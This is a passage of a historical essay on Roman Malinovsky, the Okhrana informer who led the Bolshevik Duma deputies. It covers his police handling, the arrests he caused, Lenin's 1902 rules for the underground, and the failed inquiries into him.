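Lenin also wanted Malinovsky to stand for the Duma that autumn. Malinovsky wanted to stand too, and pointed out to the police how convenient it would be to have an informer there. Beletsky thought Malinovsky was hoping for a higher salary. The interior minister, Alexander Makarov, approved the proposal, and Beletsky and his assistant Sergei Vissarionov told the Moscow section in coded telegrams to help.

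Malinovsky's criminal record legally barred him from the Duma. He travelled to his home district in Poland and, with the help of the police, bribed officials for a certificate stating that he had never been convicted.

A candidate also had to have worked at his factory for the six months before the election. Malinovsky had a job at a small factory near Moscow. A few weeks before he would have qualified, he quarrelled with the foreman, who threatened to dismiss him. The police arrested the foreman and held him until the election was over. The factory dismissed Malinovsky anyway, and he bribed a clerk to certify that he was on leave.

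According to Lenin, the police also removed the competitors of Malinovsky, the Bolshevik candidate. Malinovsky was popular in his own right, though. Badayev, who had every reason to belittle him, writes that he was liked well enough to win the nomination easily. He needed the police to help him get around the law, which an honest candidate with his record could not have done so easily.

### A deputy with two editors

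Malinovsky was a success in public. Lenin wrote that for the first time the party had an outstanding workers' leader in the Duma, and Badayev concedes that Malinovsky's gift for oratory made him one of the group's most frequent speakers. Malinovsky sent both Lenin and Beletsky advance copies of his speeches. After the revolution, investigators found drafts with corrections in Beletsky's handwriting.

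The corrections probably explain why Badayev found so little revolutionary content in the speeches. He also mentions Malinovsky's "omissions" in the Social Democrats' reply to the government when the Duma opened, so the arrangement with the police seems to have worked from the start.

Before speeches outside the Duma, Malinovsky and the police agreed where officers would cut him off. Officers stopped him this way at a congress of clerical workers in Moscow. The audience saw the police silence a radical just as he was getting to the point, which must have improved his reputation.

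Beletsky said that he had ordered Malinovsky to do everything he could to deepen the split in the RSDLP. He testified that his whole policy was meant to give the party no chance of uniting, and summed it up as *divide et impera*, "divide and rule". A letter from the time supports this testimony, which a disgraced official might have invented to explain why he had put a criminal into parliament. In December 1912 Vissarionov wrote to the interior minister that it might be possible to induce the six Bolshevik deputies to split the Social Democratic group. He noted that Lenin was in favour and cited a letter of Lenin's that Malinovsky had supplied.

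The group did split in November 1913, and Malinovsky became chairman of the Bolshevik half. It is hard to say how much he contributed, because Lenin also wanted a split and had been urging him since the previous autumn not to unite with the Mensheviks. Malinovsky could therefore obey both Lenin and Beletsky. He did not always push for a break. Soon after one visit to Lenin, he read a conciliatory speech in the Duma, perhaps to avoid suspicion. Lauchlan's outline of the Okhrana myth includes the idea that the Okhrana largely supported the Bolsheviks to weaken the Social Democrats. Vissarionov's letter supports the more modest claim that the police saw a quarrel already under way and used their agent to encourage it.

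### What he told the police

Once Malinovsky was a deputy, Beletsky handled him personally. The St Petersburg police called him "X" in their documents and paid for a telephone in his apartment, on which he and Beletsky spoke in code. They met in private rooms in restaurants, where Beletsky asked questions from a list he had prepared and Vissarionov wrote down the answers.

Many of the questions must have concerned *Pravda*. Malinovsky reported who came to editorial meetings, what they decided and how much money the paper had, so Beletsky could time fines and confiscations for when it could least afford them. He also handed over subscribers' names. He told the police where the other deputies planned to travel and what they thought of conditions in the places they visited. Once he let Beletsky look through the deputies' files and copy what interested him. Another time he gave the police most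 of a shipment of illegal literature that the party had brought to St Petersburg with great difficulty.

The party kept giving Malinovsky work that he could betray to the police. Wolfe writes that it put him in charge of setting up a secret printing plant in Russia, which was soon discovered. He also helped start a Bolshevik newspaper in Moscow, which closed when the police arrested its editor. As a popular deputy, he could travel anywhere, and the police usually waited long enough after his visits before making arrests to keep suspicion off him.

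The police drew suspicion to Malinovsky by arresting Elena Rozmirovich, whom Lenin had sent from Austria to be the Bolshevik deputies' secretary. On Malinovsky's advice, they arrested her in Kiev, away from the capital, in February 1913, but few people had known she was coming. Her husband, Alexander Troyanovsky, wrote to her father by registered post that he knew who had betrayed her and meant to settle accounts with him. The police read the letter, as Troyanovsky had evidently intended. Beletsky testified that Malinovsky became hysterical when he saw it and demanded Rozmirovich's release, and that Beletsky agreed in order to keep his agent. The release protected Malinovsky from Troyanovsky, but it also confirmed to Troyanovsky that he had guessed correctly.

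Sources differ on how much the police paid Malinovsky. Badayev reports that his salary rose from 500 to 700 rubles a month, with extra for special information, and Wolfe adds an intermediate step of 600. Simon Sebag Montefiore, in *Young Stalin* (2007), gives 8,000 rubles a year, which he says was 1,000 more than the director of the Police Department earned. That is about 667 rubles a month, which is consistent with the other figures for a year in which the salary rose. The Spartacus page reports that Malinovsky admitted in court to receiving 6,600 rubles from the Okhrana. This cannot be the total, because the Okhrana paid him nearly that much in his first year as a deputy.

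### The arrests of Sverdlov and Stalin

In February 1913 the police decided that arresting two Bolsheviks who had escaped from exile was worth some risk to their agent, Malinovsky. One was Yakov Sverdlov, who was hiding in Badayev's apartment when the janitor came asking about him. Badayev and Malinovsky agreed to move him that night. The two deputies went outside, saw nobody and lit cigarettes to signal Sverdlov to come out into the courtyard. They helped him over a wall, across a timber yard and over a second wall to the embankment, where a cab was waiting. He went first to Malinovsky's room and then to the home of Grigory Petrovsky, another deputy. Malinovsky telephoned Petrovsky's address to the police, who arrested Sverdlov there the same night, 10 February.

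David Shub, a Menshevik who published a biography of Lenin in 1948, tells almost the same story but places it in late summer. He must be wrong about the date, because Sverdlov was in Siberia by July.

Stalin's arrest followed on 23 February, at a *Pravda* benefit concert in the Kalashnikov hall. Party members used such evenings to meet people they could not safely meet elsewhere. Badayev and Montefiore both write that Malinovsky informed on Stalin, but they differ on how much else he did. In Badayev's account, Stalin decided to go and Malinovsky told the police. In Montefiore's, Malinovsky talked Stalin into going and lent him a suit and a silk cravat. He was talking to Stalin when the detectives arrived, and he shouted after him that he would get him freed. Badayev published his memoir in 1929, when Stalin was in power, and would have had good reason to leave out anything that made Stalin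 look gullible.

In July Malinovsky warned the police that Sverdlov and Stalin planned to escape from Turukhansk, their place of exile in northern Siberia. His conduct that year is hard to reconcile with Beletsky's claim to have excused him from betraying individuals. Badayev says that the police were very careful about arresting people who worked closely with Malinovsky but demanded his help with Sverdlov and Stalin. Beletsky's exemption was probably real but did not cover anyone important enough.

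### Chernomazov and Zhitomirsky

Malinovsky also persuaded Lenin to make another agent, Miron Chernomazov, the editor of *Pravda*, at a Central Committee meeting abroad at the end of December 1912. Stalin had wanted the job to go to Stepan Shaumyan, an organizer from the Caucasus. The police could now check Malinovsky's reports on the paper against Chernomazov's. They could also influence what *Pravda* printed through its editor, which put them on both sides of the paper's dealings with the censors.

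Yakov Zhitomirsky had been close to Lenin for longer than either of them. The Okhrana recruited him in 1902, when he was a student in Berlin, and he reported on the Social Democrats there until the German authorities expelled the Bolsheviks in 1907. He then moved to Paris and kept informing. His comrades trusted him with some of their most dangerous work. In 1908 they gave him twenty 500-ruble notes to exchange, which Bolsheviks had stolen from a bank shipment in Tiflis, in the Caucasus, the year before. When he could not exchange them, he passed all 10,000 rubles to Vissarionov, who was visiting Paris.

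Burtsev, the émigré editor who had exposed Azef, eventually warned Lenin about Zhitomirsky, and Lenin sent Malinovsky to find out what Burtsev knew. Beletsky also told Malinovsky to find out which Bolsheviks Burtsev suspected and which officials were giving him information. Wolfe took this account from Burtsev, who said he did not begin to suspect Malinovsky until the end of 1916.

Wolfe heard a less flattering version from Boris Nikolaevsky, Azef's biographer, who had interviewed Burtsev many times. According to Nikolaevsky, a police official named Syrkin had told Burtsev that someone very close to Lenin was an agent, and Burtsev had not worked anything out for himself. Syrkin had also offered to give the details to a person he could trust. Burtsev asked Lenin to come in person or send a man he trusted absolutely. Lenin sent Malinovsky, Burtsev told him about Syrkin, and Malinovsky reported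 Syrkin to the head of the Moscow section. The authorities dismissed Syrkin and exiled him to Siberia.

Nikolaevsky's version is more believable, because Burtsev had a reputation as a detective to protect and reason to be ashamed of losing a source. In both versions, though, Lenin unknowingly sent one police agent to investigate another. Zhitomirsky remained undiscovered until the Provisional Government opened the police archives in 1917.

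### Dismissal

By early 1914 Malinovsky was losing his protectors. Dzhunkovsky, the new assistant minister in charge of the police, replaced Beletsky and Vissarionov with his own men and decided to get rid of Malinovsky as well. He told the Duma's chairman, Mikhail Rodzyanko, that Malinovsky was a police agent and made him promise to keep it secret.

It is not clear when Dzhunkovsky told Rodzyanko about Malinovsky. Lenin (1917), in *Prosecute Rodzyanko and Junkovsky for Concealing an Agent Provocateur!*, cited the Provisional Government's inquiry, which had found that Rodzyanko and Dzhunkovsky both knew by 7 May 1914. A few days later, Lenin (1917), in *How Rodzyanko is Trying to Justify Himself*, seized on a newspaper interview in which Rodzyanko gave the date as 22 April. According to Badayev, Rodzyanko said that on the morning several suspended deputies were due to return to the Duma,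 an unknown caller told him what they were going to say in their declaration. He made inquiries, and Dzhunkovsky then told him about Malinovsky. This would have been on 7 May. If the date in the interview is right, Rodzyanko knew for more than two weeks that a police agent was leading a party in the Duma.

Malinovsky resigned on 8 May. He walked into Rodzyanko's office, threw a paper on the table and said goodbye. The other Bolshevik deputies twice sent Petrovsky to fetch him, but each time he refused to come or explain himself. He went abroad that evening with a final payment of 6,000 rubles from the police.

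Dzhunkovsky may have wanted to discredit his predecessors, as Badayev suspects, since he was removing Beletsky's people at the time. But he also closed the provincial sections, which suggests that his stated objection to a police agent in parliament was sincere. The editors of Lenin's collected works say that he and Rodzyanko wanted to spare the Duma and the ministers a scandal. This most convincingly explains why he removed Malinovsky with a large payment and a promise of silence, though he may have had the other motives too. Five years earlier, the Azef affair had shown how much damage an exposed agent could do to the government.

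Malinovsky claimed in court that he had left voluntarily, for personal and moral reasons, and with Beletsky's permission. Badayev answers that after Beletsky lost his post, Malinovsky begged him for help getting back in touch with the Police Department, which a man who had left for moral reasons would hardly have done.

### Prison camp, return and trial

Malinovsky joined Lenin in Austria, where a party commission looked into the rumours and cleared him of spying. When war broke out he served in the Russian army. According to Elwood's *Roman Malinovsky*, he fought in about eleven battles before the Germans wounded and captured him. They sent him to a camp at Altengrabow, near Magdeburg, where he lectured other prisoners on political economy, handed out Bolshevik literature, and helped build a library of 1,011 books. In the first half of 1916 he wrote Lenin five letters about the soldiers'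 mood. He later said that socialism first became his religion in the camp. Elwood cannot tell whether this was conviction, remorse, boredom or a need for something to do, but the police were no longer paying him by then, so money does not explain it.

Accounts differ on the evidence against Malinovsky after the February Revolution. Elwood writes that the papers seized from police offices in Moscow and the capital contained no basis for a case, although the Menshevik press kept up the accusations. Badayev and the editors of Lenin's works say that the police archives exposed him in 1917. Both accounts could be right about different months. Investigators may well have found nothing at first in the security sections' burned and weeded files, and by June the commission could establish his guilt from what Dzhunkovsky and other officials told it. According to Badayev, the prosecution had volumes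 of police documents for the trial.

Malinovsky returned to Russia in the autumn of 1918, knowing that the Bolsheviks had learned he had been a police agent. According to Elwood, he gave himself up on 23 October at the Smolny Institute, the Bolshevik headquarters in Petrograd, and was then transferred to Moscow and interrogated for nine days. According to the Spartacus page, he crossed the border on 2 November and asked to see Lenin on three successive days, until Zinoviev had him arrested. The Spartacus account leaves no time for an interrogation before the trial on 5 November, so Elwood's dates are more plausible.

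Wolfe leaves open why Malinovsky returned. Badayev calls it a gambler's last throw, and Shub thinks Malinovsky expected Lenin to save him. According to Burtsev, Malinovsky said he would rather die in public than live in obscurity somewhere like Argentina. His behaviour in court could suggest either that he hoped to be saved or that he was ready to die. He told the judges he expected to die and deserved to, but Shub reports that he trembled when he heard the sentence.

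One of the prosecutors, Nikolai Krylenko, had worked for Malinovsky until the police arrested him in December 1913. Malinovsky did not deny the charges, but argued that the police had forced him into the work and that his information had done little real damage. He described years of remorse, but admitted that he felt none once he had agreed to serve. When a judge asked why he had accepted the 6,000 rubles, he said the Okhrana would have suspected him of playing a double game if he had refused. The judge replied that he had already proved his loyalty by handing over the party's best people. Malinovsky also claimed to have confessed everything to Lenin in 1914, though Lenin's wife, Nadezhda Krupskaya, remembered Lenin doubting him only once, and briefly.

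Lenin attended the trial. Shub, relying on the Bolshevik witness Olga Anikst, describes him sitting for hours with his head bent over a pad, writing. He looked up and nodded when the defence counsel said that Malinovsky would never have become a spy if he had had friends to guide him. A group of workers from Petrograd demanded to watch the execution, apparently because they feared Lenin would commute the sentence. Lenin did not, and a firing squad shot Malinovsky that night. Executed Today places the execution in the Kremlin, in the early hours of 6 November.

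## How the Bolsheviks guarded against agents and judged accusations

In 1902, nearly ten years before he met Malinovsky in Prague, Lenin set out how an illegal party should organize itself to survive the police, first in a pamphlet and then in a long letter to a comrade in St Petersburg. The Bolsheviks later ran their underground on roughly the same lines. When two of his own followers warned Lenin that Malinovsky was an agent, he threatened to expel them.

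### The dozen and the hundred

Russian Marxists in the 1890s worked in small local circles, many of them started by students, and the police broke them up quickly. *What Is To Be Done?* quotes a contributor to the émigré journal *Rabocheye Dyelo* who thought that a young agitator could work for four to six months before the arrests came, which often destroyed the whole organization. Lenin blamed amateurism. The police already knew most of the leaders from their student days. They let a circle work long enough to provide evidence for a trial, then raided it and left a few known members free "for breeding". Lenin writes that revolutionaries and gendarmes were both using this expression by 1902, and Muravyov quoted it against the police in 1917. Lenin therefore knew, long before Malinovsky's convenient releases, that the police might leave a revolutionary free on purpose.

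*Svoboda*, a journal for workers, concluded from the raids that the police could wipe out a dozen wise men in an instant, but that nobody could wreck an organization that embraced the masses. Lenin replied that this confused a movement with an organization. He argued that the police could never root out a movement with thousands of supporters, however badly its leaders ran it, but that they were rooting out organizations all the time. He insisted that a dozen wise men were far harder to catch than a hundred fools. By wise men he meant professional revolutionaries who had trained themselves to evade the police, whether they had started as students or as workers. He did not want a talented worker to spend eleven hours a day in a factory. He wanted the party to support such a man, send him underground in good time and move him from place to place, so that he could hold out for at least a few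 years.

Lenin wanted a small organization surrounded by as many helpers as possible, each with one small task. He thought that the smaller the task, the harder it would be for the police to catch all the helpers, or to turn a petty arrest into a case that justified the expense. But he didn't want the helpers enrolled in a formal structure. Some St Petersburg Marxists had drafted rules for a secret workers' organization, with 52 paragraphs, a group in every factory, three stages of elections and monthly accounts for everyone who paid into the fund. Lenin called this a paradise for the police, who would only have to infiltrate a factory's fund to confiscate the money and arrest the best people. He preferred to sell stamped coupons, or to collect money without paperwork and report the totals in code in an illegal newspaper.

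Lenin's argument for a small, experienced party is a good answer to detectives and raids. Every extra member is another person whom a detective can follow or a gendarme can frighten, and experience makes people harder to catch. A small party also gives an agent fewer ways in. But an agent who joins a group of a dozen will learn much more than one who joins a crowd of a hundred, and Lenin left this out of the five propositions that summed up his case.

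### Trust in place of elections

Lenin's opponents wanted the party to elect its officers. He contrasted Russia with Germany, where the Social Democrats worked in public and any member could find out how a politician had begun and how he had behaved in a difficult moment, and vote accordingly. Lenin thought this constant scrutiny put people in the jobs that suited them and made them feel the effects of their mistakes. In Russia, a revolutionary had to hide his identity from nine out of ten of the people voting on him. Lenin concluded that elections under the autocracy were useless, because no revolutionary organization could really hold them, and harmful, because trying to hold them would make mass raids easier.

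Lenin proposed to rely on strict secrecy, strict selection and professional training, which he expected to create complete confidence among comrades. He denied that this would free the leaders from all control, writing that real revolutionaries would stop at nothing to rid themselves of an unworthy member. But they first had to discover that the member was unworthy. A German Social Democrat could learn this from the newspapers, while most of his Russian counterparts would know only what their leaders told them. The leaders would therefore have to judge one another, even though Lenin was asking them to trust one another completely.

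Lenin also warned in the pamphlet that the police watched open meetings and legal societies to pick out the most ardent workers, and tried to use these organizations to plant agents in the illegal ones. This warning fits Malinovsky closely, since he made his name as secretary of a legal trade union. But after 1905 the party found many of its ablest workers in the unions, so it could not have acted on the warning without cutting itself off from them.

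### The rules of 1902

*A Letter to a Comrade on Our Organisational Tasks* (Lenin, 1902) set out a plan for the party in reply to draft rules for the St Petersburg organization, which A. A. Shneyerson, a Social Democrat there, had sent to Lenin. The party would have two centres. A newspaper, safely abroad, would provide the ideas, and a Central Committee would direct the practical work. In each city a small committee would vote in its own new members (co-optation) and appoint the groups below it, down to the factories. The committee would assign members to cross-examine candidates for the factory groups, test some of them and send the list back for approval.

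Most of the plan limited what any one person could give away. In each circle, only the committee's appointee could contact it directly, and everyone else had to send messages through him. Only people with a record of caution would get the newspaper's address, but several in each district would have it so that one arrest would not cut the connection. Committees would choose substitutes in advance. Lenin disliked large regular meetings because agents could get into them and detectives could follow people away from them. If a committee gathered 30 to 100 people, perhaps in the woods in summer, it should send only one or two of its best members and make sure those present did not all know one another as representatives of circles.

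Lenin wanted special groups to track down spies. He accepted that killing a spy might sometimes be unavoidable but thought it a mistake to make this a regular practice. He preferred to expose spies and teach workers to recognize them.

Information was supposed to flow freely only towards the centre. Each circle had to send the central bodies regular reports on its work and membership, with the names and addresses of several members. Lenin argued that if the police arrested a committee, the centre could then find replacements and restart the work, and if a suspicious person turned up in one town, it could warn the others. He compared the centre to a conductor who has to know who is playing which fiddle, and who is out of tune. Limiting what ordinary members knew about each other made the party more dependent on whoever kept these lists.

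Lenin foresaw a version of this problem. He acknowledged that strict centralization could ruin the movement if the centre happened to include an incapable person with enormous power, and wrote that no rule could prevent this. The only remedy he offered was what he called comradely influence, in which the lower groups would pass resolutions, appeal to the Central Committee and the newspaper, and if necessary get the person removed. But he was writing about incompetent leaders, whose failures may eventually give them away, whereas a capable agent can do his party work well for years, as Malinovsky did.

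The police could have studied all this, because they found copies of Lenin's letter in raids from Riga to Irkutsk between 1902 and 1905. Shneyerson's comrades had duplicated the letter and copied it by hand. The Okhrana would already have known that a party's centre knew more than its branches, but any officer who read the letter would have seen how much more the Bolsheviks' centre was meant to know.

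### The rules in use

Bolsheviks in the underground used false names, often with false passports to match. In *Memoirs of a Bolshevik*, Piatnitsky (1926), a carpenter's son born Iosif Tarshis, describes calling himself "Piatnitsa", or "Friday", a name he kept for the rest of his life. A false name could get past a janitor with a list, but it gave little protection from a comrade who was informing for the police. According to Historical Passages (2011), a blog that retells Piatnitsky's life, the police had his photograph when they arrested him in Samara in 1914, and he guessed that it came from Zhitomirsky, the agent in the Paris emigration. He published his account years after the police archives had exposed Zhitomirsky, so hindsight may have influenced the guess.

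To get letters past the black cabinets, party correspondents wrote in invisible ink between the lines of an innocent letter, put names and addresses into cipher, and posted it to someone the police had no reason to watch. Letters were also at risk outside Russia, where Serge writes that the Okhrana's Paris bureau employed people to read revolutionaries' correspondence. These precautions did not protect letters that the recipient kept. When the police searched the apartment of one workers' delegate in January 1910, they found two letters from Zinoviev with instructions for using legal organizations.

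People who had lost touch with the party found it hard to get back in. In a memoir reposted by the Marxist-Leninist Archive (2022), a Social Democrat describes visiting the office of *Zvezda*, a legal Bolshevik newspaper, where he met two experienced party workers. As a stranger, he hardly dared to mention party work because he was afraid they would take him for a provocateur. One of them began to trust him only after three months. This caution could stop a detective the party didn't know, but it was directed at newcomers, and the police recruited most of their best agents from people the party already knew.

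The table compares the threat that each precaution met with what an agent in Malinovsky's position could do about it.

| Precaution | Threat it met | What an agent on the Central Committee could do |
|---|---|---|
| False names and passports | Detectives and janitors looking for a particular person | Tell the police the real name behind the false one |
| Ciphers, invisible ink and separate addresses for mail | Officials opening letters | Receive the letter himself and pass on a copy |
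| One contact person for each circle | A prisoner who talked, or an agent in the ranks | Learn the names from reports sent to the centre |
| Small meetings by invitation | Agents in a crowd, and detectives following people home | Attend, and report everything |
| Appointment and vetting by the committee | Strangers sent by the police | Recommend another agent, as Malinovsky recommended Chernomazov |
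| Substitutes chosen in advance | The arrest of a whole committee | Report the substitutes, or move up into the vacancy |
| Warnings about suspects | An agent whom somebody had noticed | Hear of the warning in time to act, or investigate it himself |

All but one of these precautions work by keeping knowledge or decisions in the hands of trusted people, so they were of little use once Malinovsky was one of them. The exception, choosing substitutes in advance, let a committee recover from arrests but did not help it find out who had caused them. The rules still helped against lesser agents. A factory worker who sold the police the time and place of a meeting could not tell them who sat on the Central Committee. Keeping the newspaper and the main leaders abroad also worked, since the Russian police could read Lenin's letters but could not arrest him in Kraków.

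Lenin had suggested sending the factory groups' contact lists out of the gendarmes' reach, which would have kept the lists from an agent inside Russia. But the head of the Russian Bureau could not appoint organizers or arrange their work without knowing who and where they were. The party could have divided Malinovsky's work among several people so that he knew less, but it was short of leaders whom the police had not arrested, and it kept giving him more work.

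### Bukharin, the Mensheviks and Rozmirovich

Nikolai Bukharin, a young member of the Bolsheviks' Moscow committee, was among the first to suspect Malinovsky. According to Shub's biography of Lenin, quoted on the Spartacus Educational page *Roman Malinovsky*, Bukharin several times arranged a secret meeting with a comrade and found police agents waiting. Each time, Malinovsky had known about the appointment, and the police arrested the man Bukharin was going to meet. They eventually arrested Bukharin himself, soon after a meeting with Malinovsky, and he wrote to Lenin that Malinovsky was a spy. Lenin replied that if Bukharin joined the campaign of slander, he would publicly brand him a traitor.

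Lenin was referring to the Mensheviks' campaign. One of their leaders, Fyodor Dan, had received an anonymous letter about Malinovsky's activities. In January 1913 Martov accused Malinovsky in print, signing the article "Ts" after his real surname, Tsederbaum. According to Montefiore, Stalin warned Dan and his wife Lydia, Martov's sister, that they would regret it if the Mensheviks denounced Malinovsky. If the story is true, Stalin was protecting Malinovsky, who betrayed him a few weeks later.

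The arrest of Elena Rozmirovich in February 1913 produced much better evidence. According to Shub, the police found important secret documents on her, which would normally have been enough to hold her, but they released her after reading a letter in which her husband, Troyanovsky, claimed to know who had betrayed her.

Troyanovsky had in effect tested the police by giving them a piece of information and watching how they reacted. Her release is hard to explain innocently, because the documents alone would have justified exile. Most likely, the police were anxious to protect an informer who was one of the few people who knew of her journey. The test alone did not identify him, but Troyanovsky went on to reconstruct her trip. He asked whom she had met in Russia and how she had come to be arrested and released, and the evidence pointed to Malinovsky.

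Troyanovsky and Bukharin then wrote to the Central Committee and demanded that Malinovsky appear before a party court. Lenin had recommended a similar remedy in 1902, an appeal to the centre against one of its members. Answering for the committee, he called their action worse than treason, forbade them to spread the rumours, and threatened to expel them if they continued. Bukharin obeyed. Troyanovsky left the party and did not rejoin until 1921. Lenin's threats are so similar to those in his earlier exchange with Bukharin that both accounts may describe the same exchange. Either way, Malinovsky belonged to the body that received the complaint, and its leader rejected it without hearing the evidence.

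The Duma deputies worked with Malinovsky every day. Badayev writes that relations were strained from the start and that they objected to his hysterical outbursts over trivial questions, which they attributed to his temperament. When he resigned in May 1914, the party could punish the breach of discipline within days because everyone had seen it. The deputies condemned him at once in *Pravda*, comparing him to a sentry who deserts his post and declaring that he had put himself outside their ranks. Workers sent telegrams and resolutions supporting them.

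### The commission of 1914

The resignation revived the Mensheviks' charges, and Malinovsky's flight to Lenin in Austrian Poland made some kind of inquiry unavoidable. Lenin led it, according to a review of Elwood's *Roman Malinovsky*, and the other members were Zinoviev, his closest associate, and Yakov Hanecki, a Polish Social Democrat. Both were Lenin's political allies. Lenin had chosen Malinovsky for the Duma, defended him for more than a year and silenced his accusers, so a finding of guilt would have meant that Lenin had misjudged him.

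The commission examined the rumours and heard from Bukharin and Rozmirovich, who both believed Malinovsky had betrayed them. The most suspicious fact was his sudden departure. Malinovsky said the police had discovered the old charge of attempted rape and threatened to publish it unless he gave up his seat.

This was a clever story. It explained why he had run away and refused to tell the other deputies anything, and it was partly true, since the charge existed and the authorities had forced him out. It was also embarrassing to tell, and people tend to believe embarrassing admissions.

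Malinovsky's past should have worried the commission more than it did. If the police could use it to drive him out of the Duma in 1914, they could have used it earlier to recruit him. At his trial in 1918, he said they had. The commission might also have asked how a man with his record could stand for election. He must have hidden it from the authorities or had their help.

The three men accepted the story and cleared Malinovsky of spying. Krupskaya later wrote that the commission had investigated all the rumours and could not obtain definite proof. It had little chance of finding any, because the proof was in police files and in the memories of a few officials, and Dzhunkovsky and Rodzyanko were keeping quiet. Even Burtsev, the best-informed spy-hunter among the émigrés, did not yet suspect Malinovsky.

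Even without police documents, the commission could have learned more than it did. It could have listed the arrests in Moscow and St Petersburg, noted who knew about each person beforehand, and checked whose name recurred. It could also have compared the Bolsheviks' losses with the Mensheviks', because Malinovsky had informed on both factions. Lenin ruled this out in a June 1914 article in the Bolshevik journal *Prosveshchenie*. He refused to join any investigation in which Martov and Dan took part, called their offer political blackmail, and dared them to sign a public accusation so that an ordinary court could punish them for slander. No ordinary court could have made the Okhrana open its files, so Martov and Dan would have had to prove their case without the best evidence.

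The commission was also wrong to require definite proof. That standard is reasonable before killing a man or publicly ruining his name, but a secret party could stop giving someone names and addresses on much weaker grounds, without announcing why. A lower standard would have made little difference by the summer of 1914, when Malinovsky had already left Russia and lost his post. It would have made a great deal of difference after Rozmirovich's release the year before, when Lenin's followers asked for a hearing and Lenin refused.

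### Why the warnings failed

Lenin blamed the charges against Malinovsky on factional enemies. He had some grounds to distrust the Mensheviks, who had much to gain from disgracing the chairman of the Bolshevik deputies, and an anonymous letter is poor evidence. But Bukharin, Rozmirovich and Troyanovsky were Bolsheviks, and Lenin treated their reports as support for the Menshevik campaign, so a loyal member could not repeat the accusation without seeming disloyal. The police had told Malinovsky to deepen the split between the factions for political reasons, but the split also protected him from accusations by either side.

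The police threw suspicion on honest people in several ways. They released innocent revolutionaries along with their agents, and Dolin helped persuade the anarchists that the veteran Muzil was a spy. A leader who believed every accusation would have helped the Okhrana discredit innocent people. That danger was a strong reason to investigate carefully, but it did little to justify refusing an inquiry. It also does not seem to have been Lenin's main reason for refusing, because in June 1914 he accused Martov and Dan, not the police, of inventing the charges.

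Bukharin's evidence was ambiguous. Detectives, opened letters, a careless landlord or a different agent could all lead the police to a meeting, and Moscow had several agents among the Bolsheviks, one of whom ran the city organization for a time. In January 1910 the police found a delegate's letters from Zinoviev. The delegate, who had attended the congress against alcoholism, blamed his arrest on an agent named Serova. By Wolfe's account, Malinovsky had betrayed a meeting of delegates to the same congress about six weeks earlier. It would have been wrong to blame one traitor for all these arrests. This objection is much weaker against Troyanovsky's evidence, which concerned a journey that few people knew about and a release that the police had no obvious reason to grant.

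Malinovsky's value to the party also made people reluctant to suspect him. Without him, the Bolsheviks would have lost their best speaker in the Duma in 1913. But Lenin still defended him a year later, after he had given up his seat, so his usefulness cannot be the whole explanation. By then, accepting that Malinovsky was guilty would have meant accepting that the Mensheviks had been right and that every decision he had taken part in since the Prague conference was open to question.

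Lenin gave another reason when he testified to the Provisional Government's commission in 1917. He said he had not believed that Malinovsky was an agent because the Okhrana would have gained less from the arrangement than the party gained from *Pravda* and its other legal work. This reasoning holds only if the police judged their own interests as Lenin did. He also said that they had completely misunderstood Bolshevism and had expected an armed uprising, which is a good explanation of why they might have made a bargain he thought foolish.

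The best evidence that personal trust affected Lenin's judgement of Malinovsky is his handling of Zhitomirsky, who had been useful for years but did not lead the party in Russia. When Burtsev, who had no stake in the quarrel between Bolsheviks and Mensheviks, warned Lenin about Zhitomirsky, Lenin took the warning seriously enough to send Malinovsky to find out more. Lenin was thus capable of investigating an old comrade when the accuser was neutral and the accused was not a favourite. Malinovsky was a favourite, and his accusers were not neutral. Factional hostility and Lenin's personal investment in Malinovsky explain the failure better than the ambiguity of the evidence does, though the ambiguity made it easier for Lenin to defend what he already believed.

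### Whether Lenin knew

Malinovsky told the court in 1918 that he had confessed everything to Lenin in 1914. If that was true, Lenin cleared a man he knew was guilty. Wolfe thought it worth asking whether he had, and listed three things that seemed to need explaining: Lenin exonerated Malinovsky against the evidence in 1914; the Bolshevik newspaper *Sotsial-Demokrat* announced in December 1916 that Malinovsky was "fully rehabilitated" after deserting his post; and Malinovsky then came back to a Russia that Lenin governed, as if he expected protection. Shub suspected that somebody had promised Malinovsky mercy.

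Lenin's 1917 argument that the party gained more from Malinovsky than the police did can also count against him. If he believed this, he had a motive to keep an agent he had detected. On this theory, he let the Okhrana pay for a first-rate Bolshevik speaker and accepted the resulting arrests.

Lenin's behaviour before 1914 makes it very unlikely that he knew Malinovsky was an agent. A leader using a known agent gives him as little as possible, but Lenin let Malinovsky take charge of a secret printing plant and choose an editor for *Pravda*, and sent Rozmirovich to work in Malinovsky's office. He also sent Malinovsky to collect the name of another police agent from Burtsev, and so lost a source inside the police. None of this helped the Bolsheviks, and Lenin could have avoided most of it without making Malinovsky suspicious. Lenin's threats to Bukharin and Troyanovsky prove little, since he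 would have wanted to silence them whether he was protecting a secret or a friend.

The claim that Malinovsky confessed in 1914 is harder to disprove, because by then he had nothing more to betray and Lenin had a political reason to hush the matter up. But the only source is Malinovsky himself, who was on trial for his life and would have benefited if the judges thought Lenin had already forgiven him. He told other convenient stories in the same speech, including that he had left the Duma of his own free will. If Lenin had been guarding a secret, saying nothing would also have been safer than rehabilitating Malinovsky in 1916, when he was in a German prison camp and most people had forgotten him. A simpler explanation for the announcement is that Lenin honestly believed Malinovsky had only deserted his post and had made up for it by spreading Bolshevik literature among the prisoners.

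Krupskaya remembered talking about the rumours with Lenin as they walked home from the Zinovievs' in Poronino, a village near Kraków. He stopped on a little bridge and said, "It may be true!" She told him it was nonsense, and he calmed down and began to abuse the Mensheviks. She was his widow when she published this and had every reason to protect his name, but someone inventing a defence would probably have left out his moment of doubt. In her account, Lenin considered the right answer and dropped it because she reassured him.

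Executed Today also openly speculates that Lenin may have realized that Malinovsky was a police agent but avoided looking further into dealings with the police, for fear of disgracing old Bolsheviks who had since become statesmen, perhaps including Stalin. The speed of the trial and execution would fit this theory, but it would equally fit the practice of Bolshevik courts in the autumn of 1918, when they had many people shot quickly. The theory also concerns what Lenin wanted to hide after the revolution more than what he had known before it.

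Lenin probably did not know that Malinovsky was a police agent until 1917. He later told the writer Maxim Gorky, "I couldn't see through that scoundrel Malinovsky." He had little to gain from this admission, and it fits how he acted while Malinovsky was in the Duma. He had been given good reasons to investigate in 1913, but no one else in the party had the authority to make him do so.

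## How much harm the agents did to the party

Malinovsky kept his Duma seat for fifteen months after Rozmirovich's arrest. During that time most of the party's underground committees were in poor shape, but the Bolsheviks' support among workers grew to its highest level in years. Any estimate of the harm has to account for both facts. An agent could get members arrested, break up committees, change the party's policy or make comrades distrust one another. Even the harm from arrests is hard to measure, because the police also used detectives and opened letters, and would have caught many of the same people without an informer.

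### Arrests

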